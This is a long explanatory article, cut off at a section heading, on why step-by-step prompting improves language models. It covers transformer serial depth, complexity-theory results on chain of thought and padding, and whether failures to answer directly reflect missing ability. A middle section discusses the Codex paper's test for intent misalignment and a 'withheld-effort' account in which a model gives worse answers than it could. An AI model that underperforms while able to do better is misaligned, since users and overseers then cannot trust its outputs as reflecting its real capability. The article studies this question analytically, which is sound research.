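# Why step-by-step prompting improves language models: added serial computation or effort the model had withheld

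## The question: what does a better answer after "think step by step" show about the earlier failure?

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks a language model to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving its final answer. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The technique dates from 2021 and 2022, and nobody seriously disputes that it helps on arithmetic, but people disagree about why. The reason affects how one should judge the same model's earlier failure, when it had to answer at once. The question may have been beyond the model, or the model may have had the ability and not used it.

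One example is a question about a juggler who has 16 balls. Half of them are golf balls, half of those are blue, and the model must work out how many blue golf balls the juggler has. GPT-3, a large model that OpenAI released in 2020, answered 8 when the prompt ended in "The answer (arabic numerals) is", which left room only for a number. When the prompt ended in "Let's think step by step", the model wrote that there were 8 golf balls and that half of them were blue, and correctly concluded that 4 were blue.

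The wrong answer, 8, is the correct result of the first halving, so the model may have stopped halfway, but that explanation does not fit other examples. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) give the case of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model's direct answer (one with no intermediate text before it) was 27, which is not the result of any step in the calculation. With steps, the model gave the correct answer, 9.

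The juggler example comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that made the puzzle famous. Its best-known result is on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that take two to eight steps each. Text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, got 10.4% of the problems right when answering directly and 40.7% with the one added sentence. On MultiArith, an easier multi-step set, its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Google's PaLM model improved about as much on GSM8K, from 12.5% to 43.0%.

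The experimenters first had the model continue from "Let's think step by step". They then gave it back the question together with the text it had written, added "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the number that followed. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, were the same with and without the added sentence, which contained no information about jugglers or golf balls. Showing the model eight sample questions with bare answers helped less, raising the GSM8K score only to 15.6%. On two sets of problems that need no multi-step calculation, the sentence made little difference (74.6% to 78.0% on one, 72.2% down to 69.6% on the other).

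Those models are now outdated, but the gap persists in newer ones. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 800 GSM8K problems. It scored 13.8% when it had to answer directly and 73.6% when it could write out steps.

### What the network does before a token appears

A rough picture of how a language model works helps explain why the steps might matter in themselves. A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the standard design, the transformer, processes them. The network turns each input token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers in sequence. In each layer, an attention step lets every position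 gather information from itself and earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then does further calculation at each position separately. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final position to choose the next token.

A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input to one new token. The network's designers fix the number of layers, L, so it is the same for easy and hard questions. To produce more text, the program appends the new token to the input and runs the network again.

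L is a limit because a layer can only work on what the layer below has produced. If one step of a calculation finishes at layer 20, a step that needs its result must happen at layer 21 or above within a single pass. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, so one pass can do a huge amount of work if the pieces do not depend on one another. But when each step needs the result of the last, one pass can do only about L steps, and making the network wider does not change this. The number of steps that must happen in sequence is the serial depth of the calculation.

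A model can get around the limit by writing tokens. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that the chain of thought is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones in a transformer. When the network writes out a result from its last layer as a token, that token becomes input to the first layer, and the next pass can use all L layers to build on it.

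The count is then simple. Writing T tokens takes T passes, and the answer takes one more. A calculation in which every step depends on the one before can run through all of them:

- rounds available to a direct answer: L
- rounds available after T written tokens: (T + 1) × L

A model with 32 layers that writes 100 tokens before answering performs 101 × 32 = 3,232 rounds, compared with 32 if it answers immediately. Feng and colleagues likewise write that with a chain of thought "the effective depth is no longer L" but grows in proportion to the length of the text.

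The figure of 3,232 is an upper limit. The model gets near it only if each token carries information that the next pass needs, and a token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry only about 17 bits. Each layer in a later pass can also use the vectors computed at earlier positions, but only those from the layer below, so this route never carries information from a higher layer to a lower one. The figure of 32 holds only for a single-token answer. As Kurtulush notes, an answer of m tokens takes m passes, though the difference is slight for a short number.

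A layer is also a crude unit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a normalisation step, which rescales the numbers between other operations, should count as a layer of its own, and whether an attention layer is "deeper" than a plain linear one. Their remedy is to break the whole network down into elementary operations on at most two numbers and to measure the longest path through them. For Google's Gemma 3 models they arrive at upper bounds between 4,490 operations for the smallest they measured and 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different set of operations and give a rule of thumb for an ordinary transformer:

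depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here d is the length of the vectors, S is the number of tokens in the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 1,024 tokens, this comes to 32 × 75 = 2,400 elementary operations in one pass. Using this finer unit does not change the comparison, since writing a hundred tokens still multiplies the available depth by roughly a hundred.

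The count is also still current. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth in open-weight models closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some designs require a different count. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so the number of loops multiplies L. A latent-reasoning model feeds its internal vectors, instead of tokens, back to the bottom of the stack, so it can carry out a long series of dependent steps without writing any of them down.

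The arithmetic shows that written steps allow more serial computation, but not that the juggler question needed it. Halving a number twice does not seem to need more than a few dozen rounds of computation, although nobody can say offhand how many layers a trained network uses to read a sentence, work out the question and halve a number. The model may instead have withheld effort on its first answer. The choice between these explanations matters most to people who want to say when a model's failure is a failure of alignment.

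### When a failure counts as misalignment

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. In an appendix, they looked for problems that greater capability would not fix. Under the usual informal definition, a model is aligned with a user if it intends to do what the user wants. Because it is far from clear what intention means for a transformer, they replaced this definition with a set of conditions that can be tested experimentally.

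1. A model is *capable* of a task X if it has the capacity, possibly latent, to perform X. Either of the following is enough to show this:
   - Someone can get the model to perform X through prompt engineering, through fine-tuning on far less data than pre-training took, through model surgery (direct changes to the network's insides), or through another technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities".
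   - Someone can construct another task Y which, as we know, the model has to do X in order to solve, and the model turns out to be capable of Y.
2. A model is *intent misaligned* if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and it is both
   - (a) capable of outputting A instead, and
   - (b) capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

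One can call this the elicitability test, since elicitation is the usual word for getting a model to show an ability it already has. The Codex paper introduced the test to argue that, when a prompt contained bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it could. The paper presents the conditions as sufficient but not necessary, so failing to meet them does not show that a model is incapable or aligned. A footnote acknowledges that the definition has problems.

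In the juggler example, B is 8 and A is 4. Condition (b) is probably met, because someone who asks how many blue golf balls there are wants the right number, and it would be odd if the model could not be brought to recognize that. The result therefore depends on condition (a). Prompt engineering is on the list, and "Let's think step by step" is a clear example of it. Under a literal reading of the test, then, GPT-3 was capable of answering 4, and its answer of 8 was a case of misalignment. The same would apply to every GSM8K problem that the added sentence turned from wrong to right, which was at least 30 in every 100.

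But the list ends with "some *other* technique" that harnesses what is latent, and the word "other" implies that prompts, light fine-tuning and surgery also add nothing. For most prompts this is a safe assumption. If a user adds "write correct code", the network does the same amount of work per token as before, and the prompt only makes it clearer what the user wants. A prompt that makes the network run a hundred more times before it answers, however, adds computation. If that extra computation is what solved the problem, success with the prompt is poor evidence about what the model could do without it.

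The clause about a task Y does not settle the question. The model reached 4 by halving 16 and then halving 8, which shows that it can do each halving when it writes text in between. It may still be unable to do both in the single pass that a direct answer allows.

The dispute therefore comes down to the phrase about harnessing and adding, and to which side of it step-by-step prompting falls on.

### Two accounts, and a mixture

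According to the *computation account*, written steps help because they add serial computation that the forward pass lacks. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) gave an early version in *Show Your Work*. They observed that a model answering in one forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot do more computation for a harder problem. They trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, for example, the model writes that 9 plus 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then reads the 1 back when it adds the next column. The scratchpad lets the calculation continue for as long as the problem requires, and it stores intermediate results that the network would otherwise have to keep in its internal vectors.

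*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) states that a transformer's depth limits the number of serial computations it can do without written steps, and that T intermediate steps raise that number to T. The figure is T rather than a multiple of the depth because the paper treats depth as a constant. A recent survey, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), also describes written tokens as effectively adding depth, and there are theorems about which classes of problem a transformer can and cannot solve without them. If this account is right, the direct answer failed because of a limit of capability, and calling that misalignment would be like blaming someone for failing to do long division in their head.

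According to the *withheld-effort account*, the model already had the ability and the prompt released it. The main argument for this is that one fixed sentence, the same for every problem, cannot teach arithmetic. Kojima and colleagues took their results to hint at "untapped" capabilities in large models that simple prompting might extract. "Withheld" need not imply a motive. Chen and colleagues suggest that Codex is better described as trying to continue its prompt in the manner of its training data than as trying to be helpful. Such a model may well produce a plausible number where a number usually comes next, even if it could have worked out a better answer.

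In the direct condition of the experiment by Kojima and colleagues, however, the prompt, not the model, ruled out written steps. To say that the model withheld effort there, one has to claim that it could have produced the right number with nothing written before it. The weaker claim, that the model could have solved the problem by writing out steps but did not, fits a different situation, in which the user asks an open question and the model answers immediately without being told to. Evidence for the weaker claim is much easier to find, but it does not establish the stronger one.

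Researchers have used the 2022 result to support both accounts. Kojima and colleagues saw it as evidence of hidden abilities. Li and colleagues cite it in support of computation, reasoning that if the bare instruction to write steps is enough to improve answers, the form of a chain of thought must matter at least as much as the information in it. Wei and colleagues draw on both accounts in a single paper. They use "elicits" in their title and write in their introduction that reasoning can be "unlocked", but the first attraction of the method they list is that a model can give additional computation to problems with more steps.

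Both explanations can be true at once. The model must already have been able to break a word problem into sensible steps, so the prompt did elicit an existing skill. Writing out those steps may then have provided serial computation that a single pass could not, whatever the prompt. The balance can also vary from problem to problem. Of the GSM8K problems that text-davinci-002 got right only with steps, some may have needed more dependent rounds of computation than its layers allow in one pass, while others may have been solvable in one pass but gone wrong for another reason.

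Comparing accuracy with and without the sentence cannot distinguish these possibilities, since they all predict an increase. They make different predictions about training the model to answer directly, with no steps. If the model already had the ability but wasn't using it, a modest amount of this training should close most of the gap. If the obstacle is serial depth, the training should stop helping once the problems have enough steps that depend on one another, even with more examples of correct answers.

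## What has been proved about transformers with and without intermediate steps

Theorists can examine part of the computation account without training any model by studying expressivity, which is what a network of a given design could compute under some setting of its weights. If they prove that a design cannot do something, no training data, fine-tuning or prompt will enable it to. A proof that a design can do something is weaker, because training may never find the right weights.

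A large enough network could in principle store the answers to any finite set of questions, so the theorems are about whether a design can be right on every input as the input length, n, grows without limit.

### Five cups and a list of shuffles

One example can carry most of the results. Five cups stand in a row, in the order A B C D E. Then comes a list of n shuffles, each of which rearranges the five places in some way, and the question is how the cups stand at the end. Suppose the list is "swap the two leftmost cups", "move the rightmost cup to the left end", and "swap the two leftmost cups" again:

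- start: A B C D E
- swap: B A C D E
- move: E B A C D
- swap: B E A C D

If the two swaps had come first, they would have cancelled out and the final order would have been E A B C D, so the order of the shuffles matters. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, and there are equally many shuffles. Theorists usually prefer the yes-or-no question of whether the whole list of shuffles returns the cups to their starting order.

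Complexity theorists sort problems into classes of difficulty by the resources needed to solve them. Five of these classes come up here. In the table, log n is roughly the number of times you can halve n before reaching 1 (about 10 for n = 1,000), and "polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

| Class | What a solution may use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | A circuit with polynomially many gates whose depth stays the same for every n; some gates test whether most of their inputs are 1 | Is the number of 1s in a string of bits odd? |
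| NC1 | A circuit of two-input gates whose depth grows in proportion to log n | Do n shuffles bring five cups back to the start? |
| L | A program whose working memory grows only in proportion to log n, enough for a few counters | Every point on a map has one arrow leading out of it. Do the arrows from X ever lead to Y? |
| NL | The same small memory, plus guesses, where one lucky series of guesses is enough | On a map of one-way streets, is there a route from X to Y? |
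| P | A program whose running time is polynomial | Given some facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C", does Z follow? |

Each class contains all the classes above it, but nobody has proved that any two of the five differ. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026) still lists whether TC0 equals P as an open question.

In the example for TC0, counting gates determine in a fixed depth whether a string has an odd number of 1s. The first row of gates tests in parallel whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to n. The next row finds the exact count, which is 7 if "at least 7" holds and "at least 8" fails. A final gate checks whether that count is odd. A longer string needs more gates but no more rows.

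### What a network can compute if it answers at once

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the central limit on what transformers can compute without intermediate steps. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision can solve only problems in TC0 if it must answer directly. Log precision means that the number of bits in each stored number grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, just enough to identify a position in the input or count across all positions.

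Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the usual way to prove such a bound, which is to replace the network piece by piece with a circuit. Multiplying or comparing two short numbers takes a small circuit of fixed depth. Attention is harder because it averages over up to n positions, but averaging is a form of counting, and majority gates can do it in fixed depth too. If each layer becomes a circuit of depth c, a network of L layers becomes a circuit of depth c × L, which does not depend on n.

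The weights enter this circuit only as constants, so changing them doesn't change its depth. The bound therefore holds for every setting of the weights, including settings that no training run would reach. If a task lies outside TC0, no amount of answer-only fine-tuning (further training on questions paired with bare answers) can make the network solve it in one pass for inputs of every length.

However, TC0 is a large class that includes multiplying and dividing n-digit numbers and finding the median of a list. Li and colleagues proved that log-precision transformers cover all of TC0 if their internal vectors can grow polynomially with n, so the bound is about as tight as it can be for networks that wide. The juggler problem's two halvings are well inside TC0, so the bound does not explain why GPT-3 did not answer 4 directly.

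If the number of bits stays constant as n grows, the limit is lower. Li and colleagues showed that such a transformer stays within AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. AC0 circuits provably cannot tell whether a long string has an odd number of 1s. Li and colleagues consider this limit more realistic because actual hardware rounds after every addition. Kolaitis and Sengupta find it less informative because it hides differences between designs.

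### Why five cups are harder than two

With two cups, each shuffle either swaps them or leaves them alone. The answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, so the problem is in TC0. More elaborate counting also works for three or four cups. These methods first fail at five cups, for the same algebraic reason that there is no general formula for equations of the fifth degree.

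David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking five cups is as hard as any problem in NC1. He used shuffles of the cups to simulate logic gates. The construction starts with two shuffles, P and Q, and two statements, x and y, each of which may be true or false. These form a list of four entries: do P if x is true, do Q if y is true, undo P if x is true, and undo Q if y is true. An entry whose condition is false leaves the cups where they are.

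If x is false, only Q and undo Q remain, and they cancel. P and undo P cancel in the same way if y is false. If both are true, the list is P, Q, undo P, undo Q. With two cups, these four steps would also cancel, because their order makes no difference. With five cups, one can choose P and Q so that the four steps move every cup to a new place. The final arrangement therefore shows whether "x and y" is true.

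A similar trick handles "not", and these two operations are enough to build any circuit. The lists can be nested, and each level of the circuit multiplies the length by at most four. A circuit of depth 10 therefore becomes a list of at most 4¹⁰ shuffles, about a million. Circuits in NC1 have depth proportional to log n, so their lists stay polynomial in length.

If a constant-depth circuit could track five cups, it could solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they are different. A transformer that answers directly has been proved to stay within TC0, but it is only a conjecture that tracking five cups lies outside TC0. If the conjecture is right, then for any fixed number of layers and any weights, the direct answer is wrong for some list of shuffles.

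Working out the result of n shuffles takes only about log₂ n successive rounds of computation, because two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle. One can combine neighbouring pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so a thousand shuffles take ten rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses this idea to build a looped transformer that tracks the cups over lists of any length, with a number of loops proportional to log n. An ordinary network with a fixed number of layers can therefore handle lists up to some length, but the result doesn't determine that length for real models.

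### Writing the arrangement after each shuffle

With intermediate steps, the network can do the task without the extra depth it otherwise seems to need as n grows. After each shuffle, it writes the current arrangement as a token, first B A C D E, then E B A C D, and so on. Each new arrangement depends only on the previous one and the next shuffle, so the network can find it in a lookup table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. A list of n shuffles takes n lookups, and the table stays the same size whether the list has ten shuffles or ten million.

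Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that this works for every regular language. A regular language is a yes-or-no problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once from left to right. In the cup example, the states are the 120 arrangements. Their transformer takes n + 1 decoding steps, n to write the new states and one to give the yes-or-no answer.

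The awkward part is finding the right shuffle. To write arrangement number 7, the network has to look at shuffle number 7 and ignore its neighbours. Attention produces averages, so a position can compute a count only as a fraction, such as 7/i at position i, and the same count has a different denominator elsewhere. Merrill and Sabharwal cancel the denominators with the normalisation step that transformers already contain. It rescales a vector to length one, so (7/i, 1/i) and (7/j, 1/j) come out identical. For two numbers q and k, the match between the rescaled vectors is

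(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

This equals 1 when q and k are the same and is less than 1 otherwise, so a head that attends only to the best match finds the right position. The score is 0.99985 for 7 against 8 and about half a trillionth below 1 for 1,000 against 1,001. The construction works only if the network can distinguish scores this close together.

### How much a given number of steps adds

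The same paper by Merrill and Sabharwal sets out how the power of a transformer grows with the number of steps it may write. Let t be that number, as a function of n, and let CoT(t) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t steps. TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems that an ordinary computer, in the simplified form of a Turing machine, can solve within a given running time or memory. Up to logarithmic factors in the running time,

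- TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t)
- CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)
- CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The last line comes from simulating the transformer on a computer. There are n + t positions, and at each of them attention looks back over at most n + t others, so the work grows with the square of n + t.

If the number of steps t grows only as log n, the steps add very little. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the network stays within L, but left open whether it might gain something over a direct answer. Li and colleagues mostly settled that question with an argument for fixed-point numbers. A circuit can try every possible chain of thought in parallel and keep the one in which each token matches what the network would have written. With two possible tokens and ten steps, there are 1,024 chains to try. When t is proportional to log n, the number of chains is polynomial in n, so a constant-depth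 circuit can try them all. Kolaitis and Sengupta accordingly place log-precision transformers with logarithmically many steps in TC0, the same class as those that write no intermediate steps.

When the number of steps t grows in proportion to the input length n, a transformer can recognize every regular language, including the five cups problem. Assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, this is the point at which steps let it do something it cannot do when answering directly. Linearly many steps also have a limit, since a computer can do whatever a transformer does with them using memory proportional to the input and in roughly quadratic time.

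A transformer can search a map of one-way streets for a route if the number of steps grows quadratically with the input length, though Merrill and Sabharwal think fewer may be enough. If the number of steps can be any polynomial in the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. Quadratic growth already means about a million written tokens for an input of 1,000 tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal call a polynomial number of passes through a large model likely intractable in practice.

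### How t written tokens imitate t steps of a computer

The proof that TIME(t) lies within CoT(t) shows what the written text has to contain. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that rests on one cell at a time, and a fixed number of internal states. At each step it reads the cell under the head, writes a symbol there, moves the head at most one cell left or right, and enters a new state. Turing machines can have several tapes, but one is enough to explain the idea.

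The transformer never writes out the tape. Each token records only what changed in one step, such as "now in state 3, wrote b, moved right". To produce the next token, the network does four things within a single forward pass:

1. It adds up all the earlier moves to find where the head is now.
2. It searches for the most recent step at which the head was on the same cell, using the matching trick described above.
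3. It reads off the symbol that the machine wrote at that step, or takes the original input symbol (or a blank) if the head has never been there.
4. It looks up what the machine does in its current state with that symbol.

None of these needs more layers when the machine runs for longer, only more text.

The construction relies on some assumptions about the transformer:

- The precision grows in proportion to log(n + t), so a longer chain of thought needs slightly more bits.
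- Each attention head divides its attention equally among the positions with the highest score and ignores all others. Actual models use softmax, which gives every position at least a little weight.
- A position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself.
- Each layer can pick out part of its input vector before normalising it, whereas the standard design normalises the whole vector.

The limits on what the transformer can do hold without the special forms of attention and normalisation. Only the positive results need them.

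Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, object that such idealised networks are too far from real ones. The earlier constructions have margins of half a trillionth, so rounding can break them at short context lengths even with 32-bit numbers. Brösamle and Eckstein instead simulate a Turing machine with ordinary softmax attention and rounded numbers. The number of written tokens is still proportional to the machine's running time plus the input length. By their calculation, a common 16-bit format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

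This result requires depth and width to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the running time. Brösamle and Eckstein prove, as a preliminary result, that a transformer with that much depth can also track five cups without writing anything, up to the list length its designers chose. The positive result about written steps therefore still holds under more realistic arithmetic, but the contrast with direct answers is less clear than when depth is fixed.

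Merrill and Sabharwal also note that their upper limits apply directly to anything a transformer could learn, but that the simulation does not show that training would produce a network that uses its steps well. For the computation account, this means the theorems make it easier to show that a task required intermediate steps than to show that a particular model used its steps to do the necessary computation.

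### Any circuit of size T

Li and colleagues proved a similar result using a different method. They showed that a transformer of constant depth and constant precision that writes T steps can compute anything a circuit of T gates can compute. Its internal vectors need only grow in proportion to log n.

The construction numbers the gates so that each one comes after the gates that feed it. The chain of thought lists the gate values in that order. For a circuit that computes "x₂ and not x₁", the network first writes the value of "not x₁", then uses that value and x₂ to write the value of the "and". The circuit's depth is not an obstacle because the network computes only one gate per token.

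The network still needs a description of the circuit's wiring. Li and colleagues put this in the position encodings, the vectors that mark each position in the text. The encoding at each position specifies the type of the next gate and where its inputs come from. The encodings must therefore be made for the particular problem, and each input length may need a different network.

The result of Li and colleagues allows a different network for each input length. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that, without some restriction, such families of networks can solve problems that no computer program can, because a designer may build the right answer for each length into the network. The result therefore shows that T tokens provide room for T dependent operations, but it is less informative about how a single model determines which operations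 to perform. The Turing machine construction is a better guide to that question because it uses one set of weights for all lengths.

### A lower bound that needs no conjecture

The case against direct answers has so far depended on the belief that TC0 and NC1 are different. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, found a task for which they could prove a limit outright. It consists of looking things up in a series of tables, where each lookup needs the result of the last. One might ask for the birthplace of the teacher of the owner of a certain house, given one table of owners, one of teachers and one of birthplaces. In the formal version the prompt contains L tables and a query, and the network must compute

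i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), and so on up to i_L = f_L(w_L, i_{L−1})

where each f is a table and each w is a part of the query.

The order of the prompt makes this hard, because the table needed last comes first and the query comes at the end. No position can attend to later ones, so the positions that hold the birthplaces get no information about which teacher's birthplace is needed. Only the positions near the end can trace the steps from the query to the answer.

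To turn this into a proof, Chen, Peng and Wu treat each part of the prompt as a player who exchanges short messages with the others, in one round per layer. The size of the messages depends on the size of the network. The proof shows, one round at a time, that many versions of the remaining tables would have led to the same messages. After L rounds, some versions that call for different answers still cannot be distinguished at the final position.

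The theorem applies to a network with L layers, H attention heads per layer, d numbers per head and p bits per number. Such a network cannot compose L functions if

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

A network with L + 1 layers can do it while being far smaller, as can a single-layer network that writes L intermediate results. This was the first proof of an advantage for chain of thought over multi-layer transformers that did not rest on an unproven conjecture. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) had already proved that a single layer cannot compose two functions whose tables are too large for it.

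This result is narrower than the conditional one. Its hard task is different for each L, and one extra layer is enough to solve it, whereas no fixed depth could solve the five-cup task if the conjecture is true. The exponent also shrinks rapidly with depth, from 1/256 for two layers to 2⁻¹²⁸ for 32, so the theorem does not constrain a network of realistic depth at any input length that will ever occur.

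### How long the chain has to be

If written steps supply missing computation, a hard enough task should need a minimum number of them. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves such minimums for an idealised transformer in which each attention head attends only to the single highest-scoring position. To decide whether a string of N bits has an odd number of 1s, this transformer needs a chain of thought whose length is at least proportional to N.

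The proof fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads always score a fixed bit higher than the free ones. Each vector in the network then depends on only a few free bits. If the chain of thought is short, fixing a few more bits determines every token in the chain and the final answer, while many input bits are still free. But flipping any free bit changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so a chain that always gives the correct answer must be long.

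The same method gives minimums for other tasks:

- For the product of two N-digit numbers, the middle digit needs a number of steps at least proportional to N. The best method that Amiri and colleagues found takes about N log N steps for the whole product, against N² for long multiplication as taught in school.
- The median of N numbers needs a number of steps proportional to N, and listing the lower half in order achieves this.
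- Finding out whether a route exists through a network of one-way links needs, in the worst case, a number of steps proportional to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points.

For any regular language, this kind of transformer either can solve the problem with no steps or needs a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to the input length. The five cups belong to the second group, because a list that swaps only the two leftmost cups is equivalent to the odd-or-even problem. No method can therefore improve on writing the arrangement after every shuffle by more than a constant factor. In practice, the chain can skip some steps. When Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers on the odd-or-even problem, the chain still worked if it contained only every second or third step, but failed when it became much sparser.

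The proofs of these minimum chain lengths don't rely on a conjecture, but they apply only to a weak, simplified model of a transformer. By this theorem, two cups also require a long chain, although a transformer that can average over positions could in principle count the swaps in a single pass. Amiri and colleagues defend the simplification partly because real transformers struggle to learn the odd-or-even problem on long inputs without written steps, even though suitable weights exist. The bounds apply to the worst case rather than the typical one, and the researchers leave open whether more realistic attention would allow much shorter chains that training can find.

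### Blank tokens add room but no depth

A chain of thought gives the network more positions at which to compute, as well as more serial depth. To separate the two effects, theorists study padding, which adds blank tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer.

The blanks are the same for every question, so they don't carry anything the network has worked out back into its input. The network can process them all in a single pass, so adding blanks allows more calculations in parallel but no more in sequence.

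Padding can supply the extra positions a transformer needs for some problems in TC0. Attention compares positions in pairs, so a network with n positions performs about n² comparisons per layer. A problem in TC0 may need a circuit with n³ gates or more, for instance to check every group of three items in a list. With 100 items, that is on the order of a million checks, compared with 10,000 pairs.

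Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that transformers of fixed depth with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. London and Kanade obtained matching results for softmax attention in 2025, where the class is TC0 with log precision and AC0 with constant precision. Svete and colleagues then showed that the result depends on precision and depth, but not on the type of attention or on the width of the vectors, as long as there are enough bits to tell all positions apart.

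If TC0 and NC1 differ, adding a million dots after the list of shuffles would not help a fixed-depth network track the five cups once the list is long enough, but writing out the n arrangements would. Amiri and colleagues found an even sharper contrast for their weaker transformer on the odd-or-even problem. It can solve the problem with a chain of real steps whose length is proportional to N, whereas a chain of dots would have to grow faster than any polynomial in N.

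A padded transformer needs more depth to go beyond TC0 without writing anything meaningful. Svete and colleagues proved that a padded transformer whose layers are looped a number of times that grows as a power of log n can solve exactly the problems solvable by threshold circuits whose depth grows at the same rate. Blank tokens add room for computation but not depth, so if an ordinary model does better when given dots alone, the improvement cannot come from added serial depth.

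## Whether the theorems apply to a real model answering a real question

A defender of the computation account might want to argue from the theorems straight to a particular failure, such as GPT-3's answer of 8 to the juggler question. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. For some kinds of problem, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer every case correctly in one pass, whatever its weights.
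2. The question that the model got wrong is a problem of one of these kinds.
3. If no such transformer can answer every case, this model could not have answered this case.
4. Therefore the model lacked the ability and was not withholding it.

Premise 1 holds unconditionally for long series of lookups, and it holds for the five cups if TC0 and NC1 differ. Premises 2 and 3 have much weaker support, and the conclusion depends on what "could not" means.

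### Where the guarantee of failure begins

Premise 3 moves from a claim about all inputs to a claim about one input. The theorems let the input grow without limit, so the failure they guarantee may occur only on texts far longer than anyone will ever write. Kolaitis and Sengupta call unlimited input a useful abstraction and point out that real models have a maximum input length, such as 256,000 tokens.

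The TC0 result does not give the length at which failure begins. The composition theorem that Chen, Peng and Wu proved does, and Kurtulush calculated it for real models. Solving the theorem's condition, H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), for the prompt length n gives the shortest prompt at which the guarantee of failure takes effect:

n* = (H × d × p)^(2^(4L))

Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28 layers with 28 heads each, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number. For this model,

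- H × d × p = 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344
- 2^(4 × 28) = 2^112 ≈ 5.2 × 10³³
- n* = 57,344^(5.2 × 10³³) ≈ 10^(2.5 × 10³⁴)

This is about 10^(10^34), a number with some 10³⁴ digits. Kurtulush used test questions of 100 to 1,000 tokens. For a 64-layer model from the same family, n* is about 10^(10^78). Even for a one-layer network of the smaller model's width, the guarantee would not apply below 57,344¹⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁶. The calculation leaves out another condition of the theorem, roughly that L must not exceed log log n, but including it could only raise the threshold.

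The task in the theorem is also much longer than a school problem. For a 28-layer network, it is a series of 28 lookups, each depending on the one before. A network with one more layer can do it, so some 28-layer network can do 27 such lookups in one pass. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps. An arithmetic step in a story is harder than a lookup in a table, but the theorem gives no reason to think that eight of them are too many for one pass.

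*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, which proved the single-layer result, also reports anecdotal evidence that large models cannot reliably compose functions with tables far smaller than the proof requires. The true limit may apply to much smaller tables than anyone can prove, or these failures may have another cause, and the theorem is compatible with both explanations.

One could try to replace the asymptotic argument with a count for a network of a given size. The count must limit the network's size as well as its depth, because a big enough lookup table can answer any finite set of questions in very few steps. A table for twenty shuffles of five cups would need 120²⁰ entries, or about 4 × 10⁴¹. To exclude such tables, Sheffield and colleagues allow at most 10²⁶ elementary operations in total when they measure depth. They add that complexity theorists think a modest increase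 in width probably cannot make up for missing depth in general. A practical version of the limit is therefore plausible.

The limit on serial steps is unlikely to rule out school arithmetic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count adding or multiplying two numbers as one operation, so the arithmetic in an eight-step problem needs a couple of dozen operations at most. Their upper bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 4,490 serial operations. A trained network can't use all of them for arithmetic, since it must also process the problem's text and it spreads each number over a long vector. But showing that a problem exceeds the limit would require a proof that every method of solving it takes more serial steps than the network has, and nobody has such a proof for a GSM8K problem.

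### How far a few dozen layers can reach

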